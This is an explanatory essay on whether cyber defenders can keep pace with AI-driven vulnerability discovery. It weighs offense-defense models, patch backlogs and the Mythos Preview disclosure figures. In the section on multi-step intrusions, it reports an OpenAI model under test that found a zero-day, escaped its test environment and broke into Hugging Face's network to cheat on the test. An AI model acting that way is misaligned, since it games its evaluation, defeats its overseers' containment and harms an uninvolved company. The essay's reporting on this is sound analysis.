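# Skeptics' arguments that cyber defenders may never catch up with AI attackers

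## The forecast that defense will win in the end, and who doubts it

Almost every program contains errors, and some let an outsider do things the program's makers meant to forbid, such as reading a stranger's files, taking over a machine or shutting it down. Attackers, from criminal gangs to intelligence services, look for these errors to exploit them, while defenders try to find and repair them. Defenders include software companies, unpaid volunteers, security firms and every hospital or water utility that runs a computer. In 2025 and 2026 AI models became good at finding these errors, and security people disagree about which side gains more from the models.

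AI developers and security researchers commonly predict that AI will favor attackers for a limited period and defenders after that. This forecast is the transition thesis. Its critics often fail to distinguish three claims: that the dangerous period will be long, that only some defenders will get through it (perhaps banks and cloud companies but not county governments), and that defenders will never catch up. Only the third flatly contradicts the forecast. Someone could expect attackers to have the advantage over rural hospitals for fifteen years and still accept the thesis.

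### The life of a flaw

In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls and routers, added a networking feature that lets a receiving computer report which stretches of data have arrived, so the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing stretches and updates it with every report. The new code checked that the end of a reported stretch was within the expected range, but it did not check the start. This mistake was harmless by itself, but the numbers that label the data wrap around after about four billion, and an attacker could place the start of a stretch about two billion positions from where it belonged. At that distance the arithmetic overflows, and the same number comes out both below one limit and above another. The program then deletes the only entry in its list, tries to attach a new entry to the one it just deleted, and crashes.

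A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that an attacker can use to gain access or cause damage. An exploit is the program or procedure that does this, in this case a specially built network message that crashes the machine receiving it. Some mistakes become vulnerabilities only later. FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, had contained a harmless error since 2003, and a reorganization of the surrounding code in 2010 made it dangerous.

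For 27 years the OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they found it at the AI company Anthropic. They gave their new model, Claude Mythos Preview, the source code on a machine cut off from the internet and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. They repeated this about a thousand times, pointing different copies of the model at different files. The search cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

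The next step is disclosure, in which the finder privately reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who looks after an open-source program and decides on its fixes. Anthropic sends a report only after the model has rechecked it and, if it is among the most serious, human specialists have confirmed it. The company publishes the details within 135 days of sending the report. Meanwhile, the maintainer writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. OpenBSD has a patch for this flaw.

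Remediation is the whole process of learning of a flaw, checking it, and writing, testing and installing a fix. A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and the time between its release and its installation on the machines that need it is called the deployment lag. Attackers work during this lag because they can use the published patch to find the flaw. The time to exploit runs from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. Carlini and colleagues tested how far a model could shorten the attackers' work by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more elaborate exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Skilled researchers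 have usually needed days to weeks for each flaw.

### What Anthropic predicted

The best-known statement of the transition thesis is in the same post, where Carlini and colleagues argue from the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, security people feared that attackers would find flaws faster with them, and the researchers concede that attackers did. But fuzzers are now standard defensive tools. The OSS-Fuzz project runs them on important open-source software so that maintainers can fix the flaws they find. The Anthropic researchers expect language models to follow the same path "eventually." Once security reaches a new equilibrium, they write, defenders will allocate their resources more efficiently and use models to fix bugs before new code ships. In the short term, attackers could gain the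 advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly, and the researchers write that the transitional period "will be fraught."

Anthropic therefore held the model back from general release and gave it first to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. Anthropic presented the program as a step toward "a durable advantage" for defenders.

The fuzzer comparison is a single precedent, and fuzzers differ from Mythos Preview in an important way. A fuzzer reports a crash and leaves a person to build the exploit, which used to be slow expert work. Mythos Preview both found flaws and built exploits. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other protections, it produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model managed two in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues also say that the improvements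 that make a model better at patching make it better at exploiting. If so, the forecast depends on defenders using the models sooner and more thoroughly than attackers, and the fuzzer precedent is encouraging but weak evidence that they will. The post gives no date for the new equilibrium, and its publisher, Anthropic, makes Mythos Preview.

### Why more effort on both sides could favor defense

A better argument that defense will win in the end predates the models. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. Their first example is a country that walls off half its border, which gives it little protection because an invader can walk around the end. Doubling the budget closes the gap, so the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first. The invader gains little even if he has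 also doubled his army.

They then applied the idea to software. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker spends effort A looking for them and the defender spends effort D, with effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever he finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

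min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days the attacker holds is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, with each unit of effort finding one flaw. At 10 units each, the attacker finds 10 flaws, the defender has missed 90 percent of them, and the attacker holds 9 zero-days. The attacker holds 25 at 50 units each, 9 at 90 units, and none at 100. In general, with N flaws and equal effort x, the attacker holds x − x²/N zero-days, a number that rises until each side can find half the flaws and then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI amounts to a large increase in everyone's effort, the transition thesis follows.

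The forecast that defense will win in the end holds at least in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. They checked that the pattern survives some changes, such as diminishing returns to effort, and found that overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender. But three of their simplifications bear directly on the skeptics' arguments.

- The conflict has a single round. The model can show that a turning point exists, but not whether it lies six months or thirty years away.
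- "The defender" is everyone with an interest in patching, taken together, and a flaw that this collective defender has found stops counting. Finding is as good as fixing, and a fix protects everybody at once. There is no deployment lag.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe are explicit about this condition: defense wins decisively if its tools find large majorities of the flaws and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

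Murphy and Stone point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that the model's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense, and that an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing. They are concerned about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching.

Winning can also be measured in different ways. The model uses the number of zero-days, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other measures, including the money each side spends, the damage attacks do and how difficult they are to carry out. These need not move together. The paper calls it "probably not so useful" to ask which side the balance favors, since the task either way is to push it toward defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise leaves open how to steer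 the balance, and warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offense too.

### Who doubts it, and how strongly

Nine days after the announcement, Naveen Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, published the sharpest-sounding attack on Anthropic's forecast. In *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026), in the magazine War on the Rocks, he wrote that "chaotic asymmetry is now inevitable" and that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI will not close the gap. Out of context, the second claim seems to mean that defenders will never catch up, but Krishnan calls Anthropic's long-run argument "plausible." He objects that similar models will be in other hands within six to 18 months, too soon for institutions that buy, test and approve software at their usual pace. He adds that an attacker needs a single flaw while a defender must find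 them all, but his conclusion concerns what defensive AI can do "in time." He also proposes remedies, including a pilot program for sharing vulnerabilities in the most critical sectors, which would make little sense if the contest were lost.

The statement with the most contributors and reviewers is the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a joint report with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. According to the SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 people contributed and more than 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in one weekend in April. The report predicts that AI will overwhelm security teams "in the near term" and holds that attackers gain more than defenders because patching is inherently limited. It calls the shorter time between a flaw's existence and the harm it does "a permanent acceleration,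 not a temporary spike." It does not treat the added risk as permanent, however, and its advice to executives says the recommended program will return risk to its level before Mythos. It compares the task to fixing computers before the year 2000 and sets the goal of "permanently closing the gap" between discovery and response. An appendix acknowledges that faster exploitation has not so far brought a proportional rise in damage. Rob Joyce, a former White House and National Security Agency official who contributed to the report, is even more hopeful about those who act on it. In *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*, Joyce (2026) writes that organizations that adopt AI agents for security "will move faster and find weaknesses first."

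Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-hunting company Bugcrowd, is harder to classify. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* quotes him on the obstacles inside large organizations: "Lag is real. Bureaucracy is real. Supply chains are real." In his view, AI tools exploit neglected layers of technology, such as forgotten firmware and routers whose makers have gone out of business. CyberScoop describes the resulting disadvantage as short-term. In runZero's *Bug bounties in the age of AI*, a summary of a conversation with him, Ellis says that AI has lowered the barrier for both sides and that the old "spy versus spy" dynamic remains, which suggests a permanent contest more than a victory for either side.

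The entrepreneur Steve Blank makes the plainest case that only some defenders will come through. In *Anthropic Mythos*, he writes that early access to Mythos will help the Fortune 100 but will not reach the county water utility, the regional hospital or the municipal emergency line, and that such organizations "will stay unpatched for years." He suggests that the attackers' advantage is temporary by heading his discussion of it "For Now." He is less consistent about the outcome, saying that there is no stable equilibrium to return to and, a few lines later, hoping that the next generation of defensive tools will create one. He also warns that a response equal to the threat today would be eight times too slow in a year and sixty-four times too slow in two. Those figures assume that the attackers' lead doubles every four months, but Blank offers no measurement to support that rate.

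Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, bases his forecast on the type of software rather than, as Blank does, the type of organization. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, he argues that the future favors defenders of new software, because AI will find and repair flaws while programmers are still writing the code. He makes no such promise for legacy systems, which are old software or hardware still in use, often without a maker who updates them. Some of them cannot be patched at all. His forecast there depends on several unknowns. If AI can write reliable patches quickly and test them on a copy of the customer's system, defenders gain the advantage; if it cannot, attackers will still have time to exploit flaws before they are fixed. He is also unsure how well AI will search programs whose source code is secret, how far it will learn to write secure code itself, and how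 many subtle flaws will remain after the obvious ones are gone. The unknown he calls "a biggie" is whether defenders can trust their own AI systems, since attackers can manipulate those too. Schneier set out to take an optimistic view, so his essay is best read as a list of the conditions defenders need in order to win.

None of these writers argues that defenders will never catch up. The bluntest statement of that view comes from a pseudonymous commenter on Schneier's essay, who writes that offense "will nearly always overcome defense" because defense must react. Among researchers, the security engineer Eric Rescorla came closest in 2005, with an argument that Garfinkel and Dafoe report. Rescorla held that a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to be one that an attacker has also found, so defensive searching removes almost none of the attacker's flaws, and more effort on both sides strongly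 favors offense. The formula above is consistent with his argument at low levels of effort. With 100 flaws and 5 units of effort on each side, the defender's work removes, on average, a quarter of one zero-day from the attacker's supply. The formula no longer supports his argument once defenders can find most of the flaws, and the support weakens earlier if both sides use similar tools that lead them to the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might produce such overlap, but they had no data to settle the question.

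## Does an attacker need only one flaw?

Security people often say that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender must find them all. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagined two men testing the same operating system, which has a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to keep him out, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

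With a million bugs at that rate, a tester hits one about every thousand hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson mistakenly credited Brian with 100,000 finds, a tenth of the total, and so with a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's bug. At Anderson's own bug rate, Brian's 10 million hours produce about 10,000 finds, or 1 percent of the bugs. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because it leaves a 99 percent chance that Brian missed Paddy's bug. Anderson also thought Brian would find that first bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. At the correct rate, Brian has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding it in ten years. Anderson's later paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* uses the same bugs with consistent numbers. In that version, an attack takes about 1,000 hours to find, and a defender who spends a million hours has "very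 little chance" of finding that particular bug first.

More generally, suppose defenders have repaired a share f of the flaws, and attackers, searching independently, have found k. Each flaw the attackers found has been repaired with probability f, and all k have been repaired with probability f^k. The chance that attackers can still use at least one is therefore 1 − f^k.

| Share of flaws repaired | Attackers found 1 | Attackers found 10 | Attackers found 100 |
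|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Defenders who have repaired 99.9 percent of the flaws will almost always stop an attacker who has found ten. If the attacker finds a hundred instead, the defenders lose the benefit of having gone from 99 to 99.9 percent. Brian is far from either level, since he would need about 230 years to find 90 percent of the flaws and another 230 to reach 99 percent.

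But AI could multiply both men's hours. If it makes each of them 100 times as productive, Paddy ends the year with about 37 bugs that Brian has missed, instead of one. If it makes them 1,000 times as productive, Paddy finds about 1,000 bugs, but Brian finds all but 0.005 percent of the total, so on average Paddy has fewer than 0.05 bugs that Brian has missed. The number of bugs Paddy can use rises and then falls, the same pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe derived from their model, so Anderson's example supports the transition thesis if both sides do enough testing.

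That result depends on every bug being equally hard to find. Real testers find the obvious bugs within minutes and then wait longer and longer for the next one. Anderson's later paper uses a model that allows for this. After t hours of testing and repair, further testing turns up failures at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. An attacker who spends A hours on software that defenders have tested for a much longer time D can expect to find about K × A/D flaws. If AI multiplies A and D by the same factor, it cancels out and the attacker finds as many flaws as before. This is better mathematical support than the original example for the claim that defenders will never catch up. But the model predicts only that neither side gains when both speed up equally, and defenders can still improve their position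 by increasing their testing faster than attackers do.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla tested whether years of searching make flaws scarcer. Using a public database of vulnerabilities, he worked out when each flaw had entered the software and checked whether discoveries slowed as programs aged. He found no statistically significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year in which they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate is constant. His data included only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, too few to reveal a slow decline.

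Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine*, a closer study of one system. They followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and traced each of 140 flaws through the source code to its origin. Of these, 87 were already there at the start. Developers removed 55 of the 87 during the first seven versions and 32 during the next eight. The statistical evidence for a decline in reports was strong, but the decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

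These studies count reported flaws, so they measure what people could find with the tools and patience of the time. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was still undiscovered when the period covered by Ozment and Schechter's study ended. Even if one kind of searcher is running out of flaws to find, a better one may still find many.

Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described such a case in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), he and his undergraduates used older GPT models to search the Linux kernel and found about 300 flaws, compared with the 479 the press had reported for Mythos. They then gave the models workflows similar to those used with Mythos, and the total rose to about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known flaws, it reached about 1,000, and the team was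 finding flaws faster than it could write them up.

Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity account, hopes that the discovery of flaws will peak. The software of the past 30 years is finite, he reasons, and AI could finish searching it. After that, only better models would find new flaws in the old code, while developers would use the same models to remove flaws from new code before release. He concedes that this may be "misplaced optimism." The Arizona results show little sign of a peak so far, since the count more than tripled through changes in method alone.

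The overlap between two searches would be a better guide to how many flaws exist than either total. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from two catches by multiplying the catches and dividing by the number of fish in both. Suppose two independent searchers find 479 and 1,000 flaws in the same code. If they have 400 flaws in common, this method gives an estimate of about 1,200 flaws in total. If they share only 50, the estimate is about 9,600, most of which neither searcher has found.

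New code also refills the supply. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) has an equation for this:

dV/dt = ν − αV

Here V is the number of unrepaired flaws that attackers can use, ν is the rate at which usable flaws arrive, and α is the share that defenders repair per unit of time. V settles at ν/α, where repairs match arrivals. If 50 flaws arrive each month and α is 0.5 per month, V settles at 100. If AI-written code triples the arrivals, V rises to 300 unless defenders also repair flaws three times as fast.

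The Alliance stresses that V never reaches zero while flaws keep arriving. This is true, but defenders can do well if V stays small but above zero. The evidence on new code comes from models that are now several generations old. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reported from earlier benchmarks that leading models often wrote insecure code, and that stronger models did so more often because they completed more of the task. The Alliance expects fewer new flaws as AI checks code during development, but a much smaller drop for legacy systems.

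Defenders can also remove flaws without finding them one by one. Anderson pointed out that if half the dangerous bugs are of one type, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Memory-safe programming languages apply the same idea to new software by preventing a large class of memory-handling mistakes. Anderson also suggested keeping the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, but he doubted that software companies would do it, because it makes life harder for the developers they want to attract.

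### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Anderson's argument, like Rescorla's, depends on different testers finding different bugs. Rescorla expected this because researchers examine different parts of a program. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that "a lot of experience" had taught him that others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question.

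One reason to side with Simon is statistical. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and every searcher has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1 percent chance of finding each hard one. An attacker and a defender would each find about 99 flaws, just under a tenth of the total, but the defender would find about 82 percent of the flaws the attacker found, because nearly all the flaws either of them finds are easy. In the formula 1 − f^k, f should therefore be the share repaired among the flaws attackers are likely to find, which can be far higher than the share repaired among all flaws.

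Guo and colleagues hypothesize that AI could reduce the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. A model's output is partly random, so two runs over the same code may lead to different flaws, and defenders could then spend more than attackers and still repair the wrong ones. Randomness alone is a weak obstacle for defenders who can repeat the search. If each run of Mythos Preview has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw, another thousand runs have a 63 percent chance of finding it again, and five thousand have a 99 percent chance.

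When flaws are cheap to rediscover, whoever searches and acts first benefits. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that European product-safety certificates record a product's security on the day it goes on sale, but a week later someone with an AI agent can find a flaw nobody knew about on that day, for around $100 an attempt. He calls fixing flaws promptly under the present rules "an unwinnable race." His remedy is defense by AI agents that run continuously, which his employer, Alias Robotics, develops.

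Attackers and defenders will find the fewest flaws in common where attackers deliberately search code that defenders neglect. Anderson noted that a second tester can quickly find several bugs in software that seemed very reliable after one person had tested it for a long time. He also doubted that volunteers would examine the smartcard drivers in Linux as closely as a hostile government might. Similar models may find similar flaws in the same file, but someone still has to direct each model to that file.

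### Attackers can afford to fail

An unreliable AI tool is more useful to an attacker than to a defender, and Guo and colleagues consider this a second reason to expect attackers to gain first. An attacker whose exploit fails can adjust it and try again, or try it on someone else. If it works on one organization in a hundred, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one. A defender whose automatic patches break one machine in a hundred can expect to break three out of 300, and one of those may run a hospital laboratory. Detection tools have a similar problem, since false alarms interrupt legitimate work and a single missed attack can cause a breach.

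Defenders therefore check what their AI tools produce, which takes people and time. Guo and colleagues expect this burden to shrink as models learn to verify their own patches and as programmers use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. They predict that the balance may gradually shift toward defenders. Tolerance of failure is most valuable to criminals who don't care whom they hit. A spy who wants one ministry's files cannot spread the failures over 300 targets, and each failure may expose the spy.

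### An intrusion takes several steps

The security engineer Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security* (2018), rejected outright the saying that an attacker needs only one flaw. He argued that every large system has flaws, so if one flaw made a system insecure, no large system would be secure and defense would be pointless. In his view, defenders win when finding and exploiting flaws unnoticed costs more than the protected assets are worth. They can confine a program so that an attacker who takes it over needs a second flaw to get further. They can store passwords in scrambled form, which makes a stolen list less valuable. They can also watch for intruders, who must then avoid any mistake that would reveal them.

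The earlier formula also gives the defender's chance of noticing an attack. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed at each, the defender has a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one. This again assumes that the steps are independent, which they aren't if the attacker switches off the monitoring at the third step. An alarm also helps only if somebody responds in time. Gaynor himself warns against overestimating one's ability to detect attacks. His economic test is also less reassuring when AI makes attacks cheaper, because a system that was too expensive to attack last year may be worth attacking now.

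*Core Collapse* combines both sides of the dispute in one formula. To reach a goal, such as a customer database, an attacker can choose among several paths, and each path has layers of defense that the attacker must get through. If b is the chance of getting through a layer, then

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers b)

where ∏ means "multiply together." Three layers with a 10 percent chance each leave the attacker a 0.1 percent chance on a single path. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 9.5 percent. More layers help the defender, and more paths help the attacker. The result is very sensitive to b: if AI doubles the attacker's chance at every layer, the risk of a breach rises from 9.5 to about 55 percent, while a fourth layer on every path would reduce the original risk to 1 percent.

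The Cloud Security Alliance calls the model conceptual and says nobody can directly measure its variables, so its numbers are illustrative. The model also treats the paths as independent, although one stolen administrator password can open many of them at once.

One of the Alliance's examples shows why counting flaws can mislead. An attacker can break into a well-defended database directly or steal a developer's login through a deceptive email. By the Alliance's assumptions, the direct route works once in ten billion attempts (the Alliance prints one in a billion, a multiplication error) and the email works about once in 2,200. Repairing more database flaws would hardly change the risk, since an attacker who steals a login may not need a software flaw. The Alliance describes the attackers' advantage as "current, not eternal," and mainly advises removing paths by cutting unneeded connections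 between systems.

A recent break-in shows that defenders can detect an intruder but can't count on doing so. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test found a zero-day in its closed test environment, escaped and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion "almost instantly" with the help of its own AI agents. He attributes this to the attack's noisy method, which involved 17,600 actions within four days, or about three a minute.

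Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Either detection came almost at once and the activity still continued for days, or detection stopped the activity but came late. Either way, the intruders had already got into a corporate network. Hugging Face then struggled to investigate because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its attempts to analyze the attack, so it had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

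Maschmeyer argues more broadly that attacking takes creativity and deception, which AI is bad at, while detection takes fast pattern recognition, which AI excels at. The model's discovery of a zero-day on its own counts against the point about creativity. The point about deception is stronger, but an agent trying to cheat on a test is a poor comparison for a spy who has months to stay hidden. Maschmeyer also accepts the transition thesis. He expects large organizations to benefit most and thinks small and medium-sized businesses will be the most attractive targets, which fits the claim that only some defenders will make it through the transition.

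### A contest between AI agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each contest, two teams had 15 minutes to protect their own vulnerable Linux machine and break into the other team's identical one. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

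Of the 46 defending agents, 25 (54.3 percent) patched at least one flaw, while 13 of the 46 attacking agents (28.3 percent) gained access to the opposing machine. This difference was statistically significant, but the defenders often damaged their own services, for instance by changing remote-login settings unrelated to the flaw. Only 11 defenders (23.9 percent) patched a flaw and kept every service available throughout, and only seven (15.2 percent) did so without an intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

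The experiment is evidence against the idea that AI always favors the attacker, but it does not show that the sides are equal. With so few contests, the true difference under the availability rule could plausibly be anywhere from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack. Twelve of the contests ended in draws, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much older than the models that now write exploits reliably. Alias Robotics makes the software that ran the agents.

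The contest also left out most of what makes defense slow. The defending agents had full administrator rights on the one machine they had to protect, so a fix took effect as soon as they made it. No supplier had to write and test a patch for thousands of customers, and no hospital had to schedule a night to shut down its systems. Each attacking agent had a single target and could not search for the organization slowest to patch. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that real organizations face delays in patching, and propose future contests with staged patching and conflicts between programs.

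## Flaws found faster than they are repaired

Outside a training contest, a flaw usually waits for someone to repair it. Suppose a team receives 100 flaws a month and can repair 80. After a year, 240 flaws are waiting, which is three months of work for the team. If arrivals then drop to 60 a month, the team clears the backlog in another year. Defenders can therefore have a large backlog and still win in the end. The backlog becomes permanent only if flaws keep arriving faster than the team can repair them.

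This model is harsher than the Cloud Security Alliance's equation, in which repairs speed up as the backlog grows. A team with fixed working hours repairs no more flaws when 1,000 are waiting than when 100 are.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, repeated a claim that 3 percent of all critical flaws on record had been found in the previous month. A reader replied that the flaws had probably been there all along and that people were now closing them at record speed. The reader is right that discovering an old flaw does not create the danger, but the flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and the organizations that run the software install it, and work can pile up at either step.

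### From discovery to patch

By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

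Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get, the company had probably missed patches released without public notice, and its reports were adding to the load on an "already-overloaded security ecosystem." Maintainers were also receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug-reporting programs, cURL's and HackerOne's IBB, to the same kind of overload.

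Skeptics read the figures less charitably. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that "almost none" of the flaws had a patch and that something about the data seemed "fishy." About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings with its totals. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, or 0.8 percent of the 26,153 claimed findings. Garrity could not reconcile that count with the 421 fixed flaws reported on Anthropic's dashboard.

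Fewer than 10 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't heard about, so neither number shows that defenders are unable to repair what AI finds. Maintainers had fixed about 9 percent of the roughly 2,300 findings that the ledger marked as fixed or as reported and awaiting a fix.

Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard, but Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May totals in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so the old and new totals can be compared. These figures cover flaws of every severity.

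| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the count of reports rose by about 21 a day and the count of patches by about three, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The 90-day window no longer explains the gap, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the early reports needed no patch, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without checking them first, and it later removed many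 duplicates from its totals.

In November, roughly 28,000 candidate flaws were still waiting to be reviewed or reported to maintainers, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step." Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had been sent to maintainers. The share of findings with a patch, now 1.7 percent, therefore depends as much on the capacity to check flaws as on the capacity to repair them.

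The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity compared flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Mythos reported five flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. That batch was unusually bad, since the outside firms confirm 94 percent of the reports they review. However, that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

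Another of Anthropic's figures is too favorable to defenders. In May the company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can include only flaws that maintainers have already patched, so it leaves out the ones that have waited longest.

Someone else may find a flaw before it is patched. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other, helpful people had found them first. An attacker could also find a flaw first. Private reporting depends on keeping the flaw secret until the patch is out, and AI makes that harder. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw when given only a rough idea of it, well before the public patch.

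Some software makers have kept up. Mozilla used a single release, Firefox 150, to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in the browser. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, concluded in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all."

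Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. The open-source maintainers in the table patched about 23 a week. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an outside finder has to report the flaw privately and wait for a volunteer to fix it. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic, which sells the tool, does not report how severe the patched flaws were or how many others the companies found and left open. Still, it suggests that repair is not inherently slow. Paid staff who control the code can repair hundreds of flaws quickly, and money could provide more such staff for open-source projects.

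When software makers repair flaws faster, their customers have more patches to install. A recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its monthly batches to keep growing for some time. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that 21 major software organizations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. The group notes that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the increase.

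### From patch to installation

The broadest data on patch installation come from Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of break-ins. The study tracks flaws in the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organizations fully repaired 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The study covered more than 13,000 organizations, and the median number of KEV flaws that each had to patch rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026).

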